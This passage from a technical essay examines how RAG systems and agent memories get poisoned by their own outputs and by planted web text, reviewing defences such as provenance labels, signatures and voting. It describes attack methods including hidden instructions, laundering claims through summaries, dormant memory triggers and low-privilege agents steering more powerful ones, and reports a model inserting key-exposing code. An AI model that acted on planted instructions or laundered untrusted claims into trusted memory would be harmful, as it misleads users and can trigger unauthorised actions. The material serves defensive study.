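Without embeddings, an agent with file tools can list a folder, search the text of its files and open the ones that look useful. The output folder is therefore itself a corpus for such an agent. In the notes for his LLM Wiki, Karpathy says that an index file with a one-line summary of each page works surprisingly well for around 100 sources and hundreds of pages.

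Suppose the building firm replaces its assistant with an agent that runs on an engineer's computer and can open the shared drive. When a colleague asks in June which adhesives have passed the fire test, the agent searches the drive for those words. The search will probably return the March report, even though the indexer is still set up correctly and the vector store still contains no reports.

*Bad Memory* includes a small example of an agent's earlier output influencing a later session. In one set of trials, Haiku 4.5 added the code that exposes a private key in six of ten first sessions and all ten second sessions. *Bad Memory* attributes the increase to the model finding the file from the first session, which already contained the code, and becoming less suspicious. Part of the increase may be chance, since Haiku added the code in eight of ten first sessions in a separate run of the same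 test. None of the other three models became more likely to add the code.

The firm's canary test for its vector store has to change for this kind of agent. The firm should save the usual test report in the output folder, start a new session with vector search switched off, and ask about the invented fact. If the agent answers correctly, it found the file directly. The folder's access log is a second check, because it records reads by the agent's account even when the answer doesn't reveal them.

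The surest fix is to take away the agent's access to its saved reports. A separate program can collect each finished report and save it under an account that the agent can't use. The agent then can't continue earlier research unless someone gives it the file.

### Connectors and scheduled syncs

A connector copies documents from a storage service into a RAG system and copies them again when they change. *Securing the RAG ingestion pipeline*, a post on the security blog of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, explains how this works in Amazon Bedrock Knowledge Bases, a managed RAG service. The documents sit in a bucket, a cloud storage container. The service adds each new file at the next sync, which processes only what has changed, and developers can also set an upload to start the sync. The service uses its records to determine which passages to insert, update or delete, and nothing in the description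 depends on who wrote the file.

If the building firm's assistant saves its reports to the bucket the service reads, the March report enters the store at the next sync. The same would happen if the firm kept its reports on a shared drive and a connector indexed the whole drive. This can happen without anyone mishandling the reports, for example if an administrator widens the connector's scope to include a useful project folder or moves the output folder during a tidy-up.

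Scripts can have the same effect as a commercial connector. One commenter on Karpathy's page describes a collection of about 7,500 notes that scripts build from live systems, including task boards and records of code changes. A program updates the collection's search index every ten minutes. If an agent wrote on one of those task boards, its text would become searchable soon after the next export.

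AWS suggests a filter for hidden text that converts each file to PDF, renders the pages as images and extracts the words with text recognition. This removes pale type on a pale background, so it would probably remove the planted instruction if the firm ingested the original web page. But if the assistant has already repeated the instruction in the March report, the instruction is now in ordinary black type, and the filter will keep it. AWS also advises developers to treat the model as an untrusted actor, which is a good reason not to give it write access to anything a connector reads.

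The firm can detect this failure before a report enters the store by listing every location the assistant can write to and every location a connector reads. Any overlap is a failure, and a script can compare the two lists each night. The firm still needs the canary test in case a list is incomplete. It should run the test after a full sync, because a test that ends before the sync finishes will pass even if the connector covers the output folder.

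### Copies that people make

An engineer might paste useful paragraphs of the March report into the firm's wiki, or attach the report to a support ticket. If the indexer reads the wiki or the tickets, the false claim enters the store without anyone checking the test certificate. Nobody decided to vouch for the text, so this isn't promotion.

*TriFleetRCA* lists an edited wiki page, a merged change to a code repository and an automatically indexed ticket as ways an attacker can reach an assistant without access to its server. A well-meaning colleague can add text by the same routes. In the study's test of a poisoned runbook, the model never repeated the planted instruction, even with the filter for incoming documents switched off.

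The test covered 20 analyses with one 14-billion-parameter model and one destructive instruction, and that instruction contradicted live evidence from the computer cluster. The false fire test is harder to resist because the assistant may see nothing that contradicts it.

Because the firewall keeps every report as a file, the firm can search the store for text copied from the reports. For each report, a script finds passages that nearly match it and excludes those that come from the report's cited sources. The remaining matches probably came from the report. The script won't find passages that a colleague has thoroughly reworded. Staff can avoid many copies by linking to a report instead of pasting from it, as long as the indexer doesn't follow links.

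Publishing a report creates copies outside the firm's control. AWS's example of how outside text gets into a knowledge base is crawling a public website, which could be the firm's own. The firm can block its own site in the assistant's web search tool. It can't block copies on sites it doesn't know about, but it may find some of them by putting a distinctive phrase in each published report and regularly searching for that phrase with the same tool.

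### Logs, caches and other agents

The conversation that produced the March report also contains the false claim. If the assistant embeds old conversations for later reference, keeping reports out of the store doesn't help much. Zha and Wang list shared message logs and cached summaries among the things that can carry planted text. To run the canary test on this route, the firm can type the string and the invented fact into a conversation without asking for a report, then ask about the fact later from a different account.

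An answer cache saves a reply and reuses it when someone asks a similar question, often to save money. Cached replies don't look like documents, so a list of indexed files won't show them. The firm can ask about a fact in a test document, change the document, let the index update, and ask again in a new session. If the old answer comes back, the system has kept it somewhere. The test also shows whether deleting the planted page would stop the assistant from repeating what it said.

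The firm's research assistant might pass all of these tests even though another agent reads its reports. For example, a purchasing agent with more authority than the assistant might look in the output folder to see which adhesive the engineers prefer and place an order. In one of Zha and Wang's tests, an agent with few permissions sent a message that led a more powerful agent to carry out an attacker's wishes using its own permissions.

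Agents that seem separate may also share memory. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code keeps one folder of automatic notes for all working copies of a code repository on the same machine. Helper agents don't normally receive the main session's notes, but a helper created as a copy of the session does. The firm therefore needs a list of every program that can read the output folder or the notes, and it should check the access logs against that list. The separation has failed if any program on the list passes the text to a model, even if the firm bought that program for another purpose.

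### Wikis that a model maintains

Some designers break the separation on purpose. In Karpathy's LLM Wiki, the model answers questions from pages it wrote earlier, and a good answer can become a new page. Karpathy argues that ordinary RAG makes the model work everything out again for each question, even if it combined the same five documents the day before. He also says people abandon wikis because the upkeep grows faster than the benefit, while a model can update 15 files at once without getting bored.

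The idea spread quickly. In *An LLM wiki changed how I work*, the technology journalist Casey Newton describes building one for the subjects he covers. Nous Research installs a set of instructions for building one, *Karpathy's LLM Wiki*, by default with Hermes Agent. Dash and colleagues found that planted text often got into this agent's memory and came back, though they did not test the wiki.

The efficiency also spreads errors. Karpathy estimates that one new source may change 10 to 15 pages. If the building firm added the planted page to such a wiki, the false fire test could end up on the page about the adhesive, the page about its manufacturer and a comparison of fire-rated products. A reader would then find several pages that agree, all based on one web page.

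Karpathy keeps the original sources unchanged and has the model periodically check the wiki for contradictions and outdated claims. He prefers to add one source at a time and read the summaries himself, though he says others may process many sources with less supervision. His review resembles the promotion step in an output firewall, except that it happens while the model is updating pages it can already read.

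One commenter has made the contradiction check stricter. When a new source arrives, the model compares it with the pages it affects. A serious contradiction stops the process until the user resolves it, and an ordinary script checks for unresolved contradictions before saving any changes. The commenter acknowledges that two old pages can contradict each other unnoticed if the model never checks them together. The check also can't catch a false claim that nothing in the wiki contradicts. It would help the building firm only if someone later added the real test certificate, because the user would then have to choose between the certificate and the wiki's claim.

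*Retrieval as Reasoning* (2026) describes a system with a safeguard called the Error Book, which handles errors including broken links, unsupported facts and contradictions between pages. The system looks for the cause of a recurring error, writes a rule to prevent it, and adds the rule to the prompt it uses to build later pages. It also repairs the affected pages and rechecks them periodically. Because the system writes the rules and later reads them back, a bad rule could affect many pages.

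Under the wiki instructions from Nous Research, the agent saves each original source with its web address, the date of collection and a hash (a short code computed from the text). If the user adds the same address again and the hash has changed, the agent flags the difference. The building firm would then notice if the manufacturer had corrected its page. It would still have to find and fix the wiki pages based on the old version, though the instructions include a log of all changes, which could help.

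Wen and Ku (2026), in *Knowledge Compounding*, make an economic case for saving answers. Their system, Qing Claw, implements Karpathy's idea and also adds the results of web searches to the wiki. They write the cost of question *i* as

*C*(*i*) = (1 − *H*) × generating + *H* × looking up + writing back

where *H* is the share of the needed information that the wiki already holds. As *H* grows, the system does less new work for each question. They argue that the tokens (the units of text that models process) spent on writing back are an investment, because they leave behind a page that later questions can use.

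In their experiment, Qing Claw answered four related questions about the content of one manual.

| Question | Tokens used by Qing Claw | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12,000 | It wrote a summary page |
| 2 | 3,000 | It answered from that page |
| 3, after a restart | 28,000 | It searched the web and added five facts to the wiki |
| 4 | 4,000 | It answered from the expanded page |

The total was 47,000 tokens, compared with an estimated 13,600 for ordinary RAG and 305,000 for giving the model the whole manual each time. Wen and Ku also projected token use over 30 days at ten questions a day. Even if most questions concerned the same subjects, their system would use 3.92 million tokens and ordinary RAG 1.02 million. The case for saving answers therefore depends on the value of the saved pages, which Wen and Ku deliberately do not quantify.

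The fourth question also shows the risk. Qing Claw answered it by reading a single file of facts from the earlier web search. If that search had found a planted page, the system would have repeated its false claim without searching the web again. Only one agent can write to the wiki, which prevents agents from overwriting each other's work but does not make the facts true. Wen and Ku cite earlier research on how errors spread, in which Xiong and colleagues found that the more a question resembles a stored record, the more closely an agent's answer follows that record.

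The building firm could still use such a wiki for a single project. An engineer who reads the pages as the model writes them can catch some errors, and she can rebuild the wiki from its original sources when she finds one. The wiki would have to stay outside every folder that the firm's general assistant can read or index. Before the engineer shared a page with the whole firm, it would need the same check as the March report.

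## Tests of storing outputs after checks

An output firewall makes the assistant repeat work already in its saved reports. Karpathy's LLM Wiki is meant to avoid this repetition. Chinthala similarly argues that storing answers is useful because models write many clarifications, summaries and syntheses that are more informative than the original passages. In Bidirectional RAG, a program checks each answer before the system stores it.

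Chinthala accepts one premise behind the firewall, that rejecting a good answer is better than accepting a bad one because a polluted corpus is hard to clean. The disagreement is over whether a program can decide which answers to accept.

### How Bidirectional RAG checks an answer

The system retrieves passages and writes an answer as usual. It then runs three checks and adds the answer to the corpus if it passes.

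The entailment check tests whether the retrieved passages support the answer. It uses a small model trained to judge whether one text implies another. For an answer *y* with *n* sentences, the score is

*G*(*y*) = (1/*n*) Σ max *P*(*x* implies *s*)

where the sum runs over the sentences *s* and the maximum over the retrieved passages *x*. Each sentence gets the score of whichever passage supports it best, and the average has to be at least 0.65.

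The citation check catches invented references:

*A*(*y*) = citations that point to a retrieved passage / all citations

Chinthala gives no minimum for this score. A citation counts if the system retrieved the passage, whether or not the passage supports the sentence.

The novelty check keeps out near-copies by comparing the answer's embedding with every document *d* in the corpus:

*N*(*y*) = 1 − max sim(*y*, *d*)

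The system rejects an answer as a duplicate only if its similarity to an existing document is above 0.90.

The system also logs why it rejected answers and adds relevant log entries to later prompts, so that the model avoids the same mistakes. Chinthala describes this as learning without polluting the corpus. The log is still a route from the model's output back to its input, and Chinthala describes no check on what the entries contain.

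### Higher coverage, unknown accuracy

Chinthala compared three systems on 500 questions from each of four sources: NQ, TriviaQA, HotpotQA (questions that require combining several documents) and the programming site Stack Overflow. Each system ran three times on each set.

| | No storage | Unchecked storage | Checked storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 20.3% | 70.5% | 40.6% |
| Documents added | 0 | 500 | 140 |
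| Citation F1 | 58.3% | 16.8% | 33.0% |
| Time per question | 31.9 s | 54.1 s | 71.0 s |

Coverage is the share of questions for which the search found a passage within a fixed distance of the question. Citation F1 combines the share of an answer's citations that were correct with the share of all correct citations that the answer included.

Chinthala calls the design safe, but the results don't include the accuracy of the answers. The problem statement sets limits on the corpus's hallucination rate and the share of generated text, but the results include neither figure. Chinthala also did not test an attack.

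Coverage doesn't measure accuracy, because a wrong answer about adhesives is as close in meaning to the next question about adhesives as a right one. Unchecked storage, the design that Chinthala warns against, had the highest coverage. Citation F1 is more informative, and on that measure checked storage scored twice as high as unchecked storage but 25 points lower than no storage.

Coverage also differed widely between the question sets, which the average doesn't show. On NQ, TriviaQA and HotpotQA, the original corpus covered none of the questions, so stored answers did not compete with documents that already covered them. On Stack Overflow, the original corpus already covered 81.3 percent, and checked storage raised this only to 84.3 percent. The building firm's store is more like the Stack Overflow case because it already holds documents about the products its staff ask about.

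Unchecked storage raised coverage on NQ from 0 to 99 percent, which is hard to explain because NQ's questions range across Wikipedia and the answer to one should rarely resemble another. Chinthala describes 400 questions in each set as training questions and 100 as test questions, yet unchecked storage added 500 documents. High coverage would be unsurprising if the system had stored answers to the test questions before measuring coverage on them, and the description of the experiment doesn't rule this out.

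The answers came from a three-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, which is small even for a model that runs on a personal computer. A stronger model would probably write better answers, and more of them might be good enough to pass. Chinthala acknowledges that 500 questions per set are too few to show how a corpus drifts over a long period.

### Why a faithful answer to a false page passes

An attacker may have written one of the passages that the entailment check relies on. Suppose the building firm runs the March report through these checks and counts the web pages the assistant read as retrieved passages. The planted page and the report both say that the adhesive passed the fire test, so the checking model might put the probability that the page implies the report's sentence at 0.98. The report also passes the citation check, because the assistant did retrieve the page it cites. It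 would probably pass the near-copy check too, because it draws on several pages and is unlikely to closely match any one of them.

Even if the retrieved passages included a genuine certificate that contradicted the sentence about the fire test, the sentence's score would not fall. The certificate might score 0.01, but the formula takes the maximum, so the score would stay at the planted page's 0.98.

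Averaging sentence scores can also let unsupported claims through. Suppose the passages support nine of a report's ten sentences with a probability of 0.9 each. The tenth gives the misread temperature limit and scores zero. The average is 0.81, well above the threshold. A report with seven sentences that score 0.95 and three that have no support averages 0.665 and still passes.

The problem gets worse once the March report is in the store. In June, the retrieved passages include that report, and the entailment check treats it like any other source, so an answer repeating the claim would score highly even if the firm had deleted the planted page in April.

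The firm could fix part of this by checking answers only against original documents, requiring every sentence to pass, and rejecting any sentence that a retrieved document contradicts. These changes would catch the misread table, and they would catch the false fire test if the search found the certificate. The claim would still pass if the planted page were the only document about that adhesive.

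### Agents that learn from their own work

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, measured the accuracy of three agents that, like those MINJA attacks, reuse their saved work as examples. One agent wrote code to answer questions about hospital records, one predicted the path a self-driving car should take, and one identified types of network attack. Most of the experiments used GPT-4o-mini.

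Each agent started with 100 or 180 examples, then did 1,200 to 2,392 tasks under four rules for adding to its memory.

| What the agent added | Hospital records, accuracy | Driving, success rate | Network attacks, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every result | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Results that a model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Results that matched the known correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

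Saving everything was worse than saving nothing for the hospital and driving agents, and made almost no difference for the network agent. Saving only correct results was best for all three, which is good evidence that keeping all outputs out of the corpus loses something useful when a reliable check exists. Relying on the model's approval helped a lot with hospital records, did harm in driving, and hardly mattered for network attacks.

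The model approved many wrong results. The hospital agent's memory grew by 1,781 records under this rule, but at 31.4 percent accuracy the agent can have answered only about 750 of its 2,392 questions correctly, so more than half of the approved records must have been wrong. Unlike a false statement about a fire test, a program that returns the wrong answer can still show the agent how the database is organized, so the wrong records may have helped anyway.

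Xiong and colleagues isolated the effect of errors by rerunning the driving agent with the same retrieved examples but replacing each stored path with the correct one. When the original agent saved every result, or every result a model approved, the gap between it and the error-free version widened as the tasks went on. The gap closed when the agent saved only correct results.

They also tried removing records that had led to poor results. When they identified poor results by comparing them with the correct answers, accuracy rose for all three agents, reaching 67.7 percent on network attacks. When an unreliable model judged the results instead, the deletions further lowered accuracy on network attacks, from 60.7 to 53.1 percent, and the driving agent's success rate, from 37.0 to 34.0 percent.

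Xiong and colleagues call the strictest rule "human evaluation", but they simulated the reviewer by comparing each result with the known answer. The bottom row of the table is therefore an upper limit on what human review could achieve. Most reports at the building firm have no known answer to compare against.

### Storing conclusions instead of answers

*Thought-Retriever* (Feng, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct evidence that a model can benefit from its own earlier conclusions. After each answer, the model condenses the question and answer into a short passage, called a thought. The system stores the thought unless the thought fails a confidence check or its similarity to an existing item reaches 0.85. Later searches cover both the original documents and the stored thoughts, so new thoughts can build on old ones.

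The main tests of the system were on writing summaries, using a Mixtral model that could receive at most 2,000 tokens of retrieved text. Scores from 0 to 1 measure how much the wording overlaps with a reference text. With the same search method over original documents only, the model scored 0.242 on summarizing one academic paper and 0.232 on summarizing five. With stored thoughts, it scored 0.290 and 0.275. The gain was smaller on writing a paper's related-work section (0.201 to 0.216) and on government reports (0.223 to 0.232). On a separate set of questions with definite answers, accuracy rose from 20 to 27 percent.

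Most of the benefit seems to come from compression. Feng and colleagues also gave the model the original passages that best matched the reference text, which a real search could not identify. Stored thoughts still did better than these passages on academic summaries, because condensed text fits more material into 2,000 tokens. The original passages did better on the government reports and a set of news events. Many current models accept far longer inputs, so they may gain less from storing thoughts.

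The confidence check is weaker than Feng and colleagues describe. They say it filters out meaningless or hallucinated thoughts, but their published prompt has the model output 0 if the answer merely says that the question can't be answered, and otherwise output 1 and write the summary. The prompt doesn't mention truth or sources. The March report answers its question, so the false fire test would pass the check.

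Their robustness test has a similar gap, because they added irrelevant thoughts to the memory but no false thoughts on the right topic. The score barely changed, at 0.207 compared with 0.208 for original documents alone, and they take this as evidence that low-quality thoughts do little harm. But a search can easily pass over an off-topic thought, and a model can easily ignore one. A false thought about exactly the right adhesive would be harder to pass over or ignore.

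Feng and colleagues also built the method into a public research assistant and showed 500 users two answers, one of which drew on stored thoughts. About 75 percent preferred that answer. This suggests that stored thoughts make answers more useful or more pleasant to read, but the users did not check the answers against the papers.

### What refusing and filtering cost

*MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) includes a control rule called RejectAll in its benchmark of attacks on agent memory. The rule refuses every new record, so it blocked all the attacks and kept none of the legitimate updates. On tasks that needed information from a legitimate update, the agents were right 2.2 percent of the time.

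That number is a poor estimate of the loss an output firewall causes. Gao and colleagues removed the necessary information from the starting memory and supplied it only in the update, so an agent that refused the update could hardly succeed. RejectAll also refuses what users and tools report, whereas the building firm's firewall loses only answers that appear nowhere in the store except in an unpromoted report. None of the studies here measures how common such answers are.

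The benchmark also shows what checks at the moment of storage can miss. Gao and colleagues built 1,227 cases of three types. In the first, one record is harmful by itself. In the second, the harm is split across several records that look innocent separately. In the third, a record has no effect until an ordinary request triggers it. One example is a stored instruction to copy every month-end financial report to an outside address. The table shows how often the agents gave the response the attacker wanted, averaged over ten models.

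| Check at storage | All cases | Single record | Split across records | Dormant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.6% | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% |
| Comparison with trusted records | 20.1% | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% |
| A model as judge | 17.8% | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% |

Both checks help considerably, but they do worse on the split and dormant attacks than on single records. A check that examines one record at a time, without the later question, has little chance of detecting these attacks. At the building firm, one report might say that a manufacturer has moved all its fire-rated adhesives into a new product range. Another, weeks later, might list the products in that range, including the failed adhesive. Neither report mentions a fire test, but an assistant that retrieves both would conclude that the adhesive is fire-rated.

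Accuracy without an attack stayed near 94 percent under both checks. This is weak evidence that the comparison check is harmless, because it writes the starting records into memory without screening them, and the attack-free tests add no records afterwards. Gao and colleagues tuned the adjustable checks to retain 85 percent of a separate sample of legitimate records, so a firm can expect to lose some good ones.

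Bhowmik (2026), in *The Price of Safety*, tested whether defences reduce accuracy in ordinary conversations that contain no attack. The study ran four defences on five long conversations, then asked 255 questions about what had been said, and repeated everything three times. None of the defences caused a detectable loss of accuracy, though the margins of error of 2.4 to 4.6 points could hide a small one. An earlier version had reported a loss of 4.4 points from one defence, but Bhowmik traced 2.9 of those points to a design mistake in which the defended and undefended systems used different models to answer.

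The defences rarely rejected anything. A model that screened each message before storage blocked 9 of 2,250. Two others, a search for typical injection phrases and a check on who had sent the message, blocked none. These defences look for signs of attack, whereas Bidirectional RAG checks whether the sources support an answer, and it rejected about 72 percent of answers. The small downsides Bhowmik found are therefore weak evidence about the downsides of a check that strict.

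Filtering memories at re-entry did damage that was harder to notice. A model judged each retrieved memory and withheld the ones it distrusted. It withheld only 2.2 percent of them, but 14.9 percent of questions lost at least one memory. An audit of 50 withheld memories found only two whose content gave any reason for distrust. Of the other 48, 26 were relevant to the question, and in three of those cases a correct answer became wrong. The model was given each memory as a short extracted statement, without the question or the memory's source message. Bhowmik suggests supplying both but did not test this.

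### A person as the gate

The promotion step in an output firewall is also a check before storage, made by a person. None of these studies measured how often such reviewers approve false reports.

The closest figures come from Feng and colleagues, who had ten volunteers rate stored thoughts. The filter's decisions matched the volunteers' judgments 96 percent of the time on single-paper summaries and 93 percent on related-work sections. The volunteers' instructions described a question and several thoughts, with no mention of source documents. A rater could therefore recognize irrelevant or incoherent thoughts, but would need to know the subject to recognize plausible false ones. The agreement shows that the model's judgments of what a good answer looks like are similar to people's.

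Gao and colleagues' reviewers knew the planted text was part of an attack, and they kept a case in the benchmark only if that text looked harmless. An engineer who approves reports by reading them through would face the same kind of text without knowing it was planted.

The sources the reviewer consults probably matter more than how carefully she reads. If she compared the report with the planted page, she would learn only that they agree. The manufacturer's certificate is useful because the person who planted the page doesn't control how it reaches her.

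The number of reports also matters. The term *p* in the earlier equation, the tainted reports that people promote by mistake, can be broken down as

*p* = *k* × *t* × *m*

where *k* is the number of reports a reviewer considers, *t* the share that are tainted, and *m* the share of tainted reports she misses. In the earlier worked example, the assistant writes 600 answers about adhesives in 30 days and half repeat the false claim. Suppose the reviewer misses a quarter of the tainted ones. If staff nominate four typical reports in that time, the expected number of tainted reports that enter the store is 0.5. If she has to approve all 600, it is 75, and she is likely to miss more than a quarter at that pace. A queue that sends every output to a person is therefore a much weaker gate than one that handles only the reports somebody wants to keep.

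Some problems can't be found by reading the report, however carefully. The engineer won't see the line of pale type when she opens the web page in a browser, so she needs to see the extracted text that the assistant received. She also can't tell from the report what it left out, such as a rival adhesive. A list of the passages that the assistant retrieved but did not cite would give her a chance to notice. Reports that are harmful only in combination may reach different reviewers months apart. To catch those, a reviewer would have to add the new report to the store temporarily, ask the assistant a few likely questions, and compare its answers with the ones it gives without the report.

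## Provenance labels as an alternative: proofs and tests

A firm could also store every report and attach a label that records where its contents came from. Staff could then still find the March report by searching, but its label would mark it as the assistant's work, based on an outside web page. During retrieval, software can use the label to rank the report lower, limit how many search results such reports fill, or hide them after a deadline. Before an action, it can let the assistant read the report but not use it to justify an order or a payment.

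This is less strict than an output firewall because the report stays in use. But the label has to be correct, and it has to stay attached to the claim about the fire test each time a model rewrites that claim.

### What a filter can't tell from the text

*SMSR* (Sharma, 2026) presents a proof that deterministic filters that read only the text can't replace provenance labels. Such a filter always makes the same decision about the same input, using the content of a stored passage and a question to decide whether the passage may enter the model's context. According to the theorem, an attacker with unlimited attempts can always find a false passage that gets through, so no such filter can guarantee a worst-case attack rate below 100 percent.

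The proof assumes that for any question there is fluent text whose embedding is as close to the question's as the attacker needs. The attacker writes a passage on the right topic and adds one false claim. In a long passage, one claim barely moves the embedding, so the passage still counts as relevant.

The theorem is too broad as worded. A filter that rejects everything lets no false passage through, and neither does one that admits only sentences matching the firm's test certificates. The proof works for filters that apply a threshold to features such as relevance or fluency. It supports the narrower conclusion that a filter can't recognize a well-written false claim without some independent access to the truth. The theorem also concerns what a determined attacker can achieve, so it doesn't estimate how many accidental errors a filter would catch.

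*Utility Under Attack* tests Aegis, a memory system built by the company of the paper's author, on 120 questions about long chat histories. For each question, a model wrote three short exchanges that asserted a false answer, for example that the user has 15 Spotify playlists when the real number is 20. Aegis screens everything before storing it, but it stopped none of these 360 false memories. With its model-based stage switched on, the same screening caught 83 percent of indirect injections in a standard test set and wrongly flagged 3.5 percent of harmless sentences that contained suspicious words.

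The false memories made up only 1.2 percent of the store, but they cut answer accuracy from 85 to 30 percent. A false memory ranked first for every question because the exchanges reused the question's wording.

### Signatures and a vote

Sharma's own defence starts by signing every legitimate write. A server uses a secret key to compute a code from the text, the session and the time, and the search ignores any entry without a valid code. This cut the success rate of attacks that wrote directly to the database from between 93 and 100 percent to zero, while accuracy on ordinary questions stayed at 90 percent. A filter based on keywords and text statistics still let through at least 87 percent of the attacks.

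The signature proves only that the entry came through the approved route. The building firm's assistant uses that route too, so the March report would have a valid signature.

For such cases Sharma adds a vote. The system retrieves 20 signed entries, draws five at random and answers from those, and does this five times. A model then classifies each answer as correct, malicious or neither, and the most common verdict decides which answer the user sees. If one of the 20 entries is false, each draw has a one in four chance of including it. The attacker needs at least three of the five draws, so the worst case is

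Σ C(5, *i*) × 0.25^*i* × 0.75^(5 − *i*) ≈ 0.104, summed over *i* = 3, 4, 5

In the test, the attack succeeded 8.0 percent of the time. Sharma also ran a version in which the attacker only asked questions and the agent wrote and signed the false memory itself. In that version, the vote lowered the success rate from 65.3 to 5.3 percent, but it also lowered accuracy on ordinary questions to 85 percent and raised the number of model calls per question from one to ten.

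The guarantee holds only while there are few false entries. With three among 13 candidates, the attack succeeded 92.7 percent of the time. Sharma's rule of thumb is to retrieve about 19 candidates for every false entry to keep the limit near 10 percent. In the earlier worked example, auto-ingestion leaves 301 tainted documents in the store after 30 days. The vote would then need about 5,700 candidates, but the store holds only 1,600 documents. The classifying model is another difficulty, because each test question came with a known right answer and a known malicious one, which the firm would not have for a new question about adhesives.

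### How a summary launders a claim

Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, uses the term "laundering" for removing the signs of an untrusted origin from a text without changing the text's effect. The building firm's assistant does this by accident in March, when it reads an untrusted page and restates the claim about the fire test in its own words. A system that labels text by author now files the claim as the assistant's, and one that judges by style classifies it as an internal report, so the claim has a better label although nobody has vouched for it.

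Louck describes two other ways to launder text. A trusted tool can repeat it, for example when the firm's approved product database returns a description that the attacker submitted. An attacker can also put the claim on several websites, so that a system that gives more trust to claims when sources agree will trust it more.

In Louck's terms, a defence is malleable if laundering can raise a label. Let *D*(*x*) be the trust level that the defence gives to item *x*, and let *τ* be any sequence of these three steps. The defence is malleable if, for some *x* and *τ*,

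*D*(*τ*(*x*)) > *D*(*x*)

without the consent of the user or a trusted source. Louck then states three theorems about an agent that writes memories, retrieves them and acts:

- If the defence decides from an item's content, or from a derivation record that depends on its content, an untrusted item can cause an action. The shortest route is to write the item, paraphrase it and act on it.
- If the system doesn't fix each item's origin when it writes the item, the same failure is possible.
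- The failure is impossible if the system fixes the origin at writing, gives derived text the lowest trust level among its sources, and raises that level only on strong evidence. This means that two independent trusted sources confirm the value in question, or that the user authorizes that exact action.

A program checked these theorems by enumerating every reachable state of a small model with three memory slots and at most two sessions. The check of the third theorem covered 3,270 states. To extend this theorem to larger systems, the program verified that no single step breaks the safety property, and Louck argues by hand that this result doesn't depend on the number of slots or sessions.

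The main assumption is that the system labels each item correctly from the channel it arrived through, such as the user's prompt, an authenticated tool or the open web. The system also has to track what each new text derives from. When it can't inspect a tool's internal workings, Louck's rule gives the output the lowest trust level among the call's inputs. If the firm applied this rule to the model, any report the model wrote after reading the open web would be untrusted, which would include most of what a research assistant writes.

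Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, measured how often this happens by having six models, the largest with 14 billion parameters, condense an agent's observations into memories. In one example, a web page contained an instruction to resume a certain workflow when setting up monitoring, and the model recorded it as the user's own workflow. In scenarios based on AgentDojo, a public test set for agents, between 96 and 100 percent of the memories presented outside content as the user's history or as an approved procedure. The prompt asked for helpful memories and didn't ask the models to track sources. That probably raised the rate, but many real systems use similar prompts.

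### Labels that limit actions

In *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026), each memory carries its writer's signature and links to the earlier memories that influenced it. An algorithm, which can be a second language model, scores the strength of each link. If a chain of links scoring above a set threshold leads back to an outside source, the system treats the memory as untrusted. The agent can still recall it, but the system refuses any sensitive tool call, such as a bank transfer, that relies on it.

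The first test of MemLineage used scripted attacks and no live model. Signatures alone stopped one of three types of attack, and MemLineage stopped all three with no loss of legitimate function. The second test used OpenAI's Codex and six banking attacks from AgentDojo. In a set-up that deliberately made the agent vulnerable to text in tool outputs, all six attacks succeeded both without a defence and with signatures alone, and none succeeded with MemLineage. In the normal set-up, only one of the six succeeded without any defence, so this test gives little evidence of how much the defence adds for a strong model.

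The threshold is a weak point because a claim can be rewritten several times. Ouyang and Hou consider a chain of links whose strength starts at 0.9 and falls by 30 percent with each step. The fifth link has a strength of 0.9 × 0.7⁴, or about 0.22, so a threshold of 0.30 would miss it. They recommend a threshold of 0.10 or lower if the system allows five steps. A lower threshold also marks more harmless memories as untrusted.

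Louck tested five kinds of defence on eight models from 2024 and 2025, using simulated payments, purchases, settings changes and data transfers. The table gives the share of attacks that led to the action the attacker wanted. Direct attacks planted the text unchanged, and laundered attacks used the three steps above.

| Defence | Direct attack | Laundered attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% |
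| Trust scores based on content | 0% | 68% |
| Derivation links, as in MemLineage | 0% | 47% |
| Controls that assume the memory is clean | 84% | 68% |
| Origin fixed at writing | 0% | 0% |

The 47 percent is compatible with Ouyang and Hou's results because they prove their guarantee only for chains in which every link stays above the threshold, and laundering breaks that condition. In Louck's version, a model judges whether an action rests on untrusted text, and the system allows the action when the result is unclear. Louck also tested refusing the action in those cases. On three models, this reduced the success rate of attacks through summaries from 78 percent to zero, but it blocked every legitimate action with an unclear origin, and 74 percent of the attacks through a trusted tool still worked.

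The test supplied correct labels, so the zeros in the last row show that the software follows its rule but are little evidence that a firm could label everything correctly. All five defences allowed every legitimate action that two trusted sources had confirmed. An action that relied on a single untrusted source went through automatically without a defence, but Louck's defence required the user to confirm it. In a further test on Mem0, a commercial memory product that rewrites what it stores, attacks succeeded in 50 percent of runs without the defence and in none with it. The labels survived the rewriting because the system kept them in a separate record.

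PPMF, a defence by Xu, Xiao and colleagues, likewise gives a condensed memory no more authority than its least trusted source, then compares that authority with the risk of the action. Any source may support reading, but only something the user has confirmed may support a purchase or a change to login details. With one 14-billion-parameter model writing the memories, 93 percent of attacks succeeded without a defence. A content filter cut this to 20 percent on a basic set of attacks but made no difference on a set designed to be less obvious. When its origin records were intact, PPMF blocked every unauthorized high-risk action and allowed the ones users had confirmed.

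These designs would protect the building firm's purchasing agent, which might otherwise order the adhesive based on the March report. The order would need the user's approval or, under Louck's rule, confirmation from two independent sources, such as the testing laboratory's register and the manufacturer's certificate. But the designs wouldn't help the colleague who asks in June which adhesives passed the test, because none of them treats an answer as a high-risk action. Louck reports that biased answers remained common under every defence tested. RTW-A, the rule for saved files that blocks reads after tainted writes, has the same gap.

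### Labels that change what the search returns

To protect answers, a label has to affect retrieval. Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, describes a memory called Nous that stores a probability for each possible value of a fact and updates it as new statements arrive. How far a statement moves the probability depends on its reliability. Nous could estimate reliability from phrasing, giving less weight to "I think" than to a flat assertion, but an attacker can simply write confidently. One planted statement earned a reliability of 0.96 this way. Singh therefore uses

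reliability = min(provenance score, content score)

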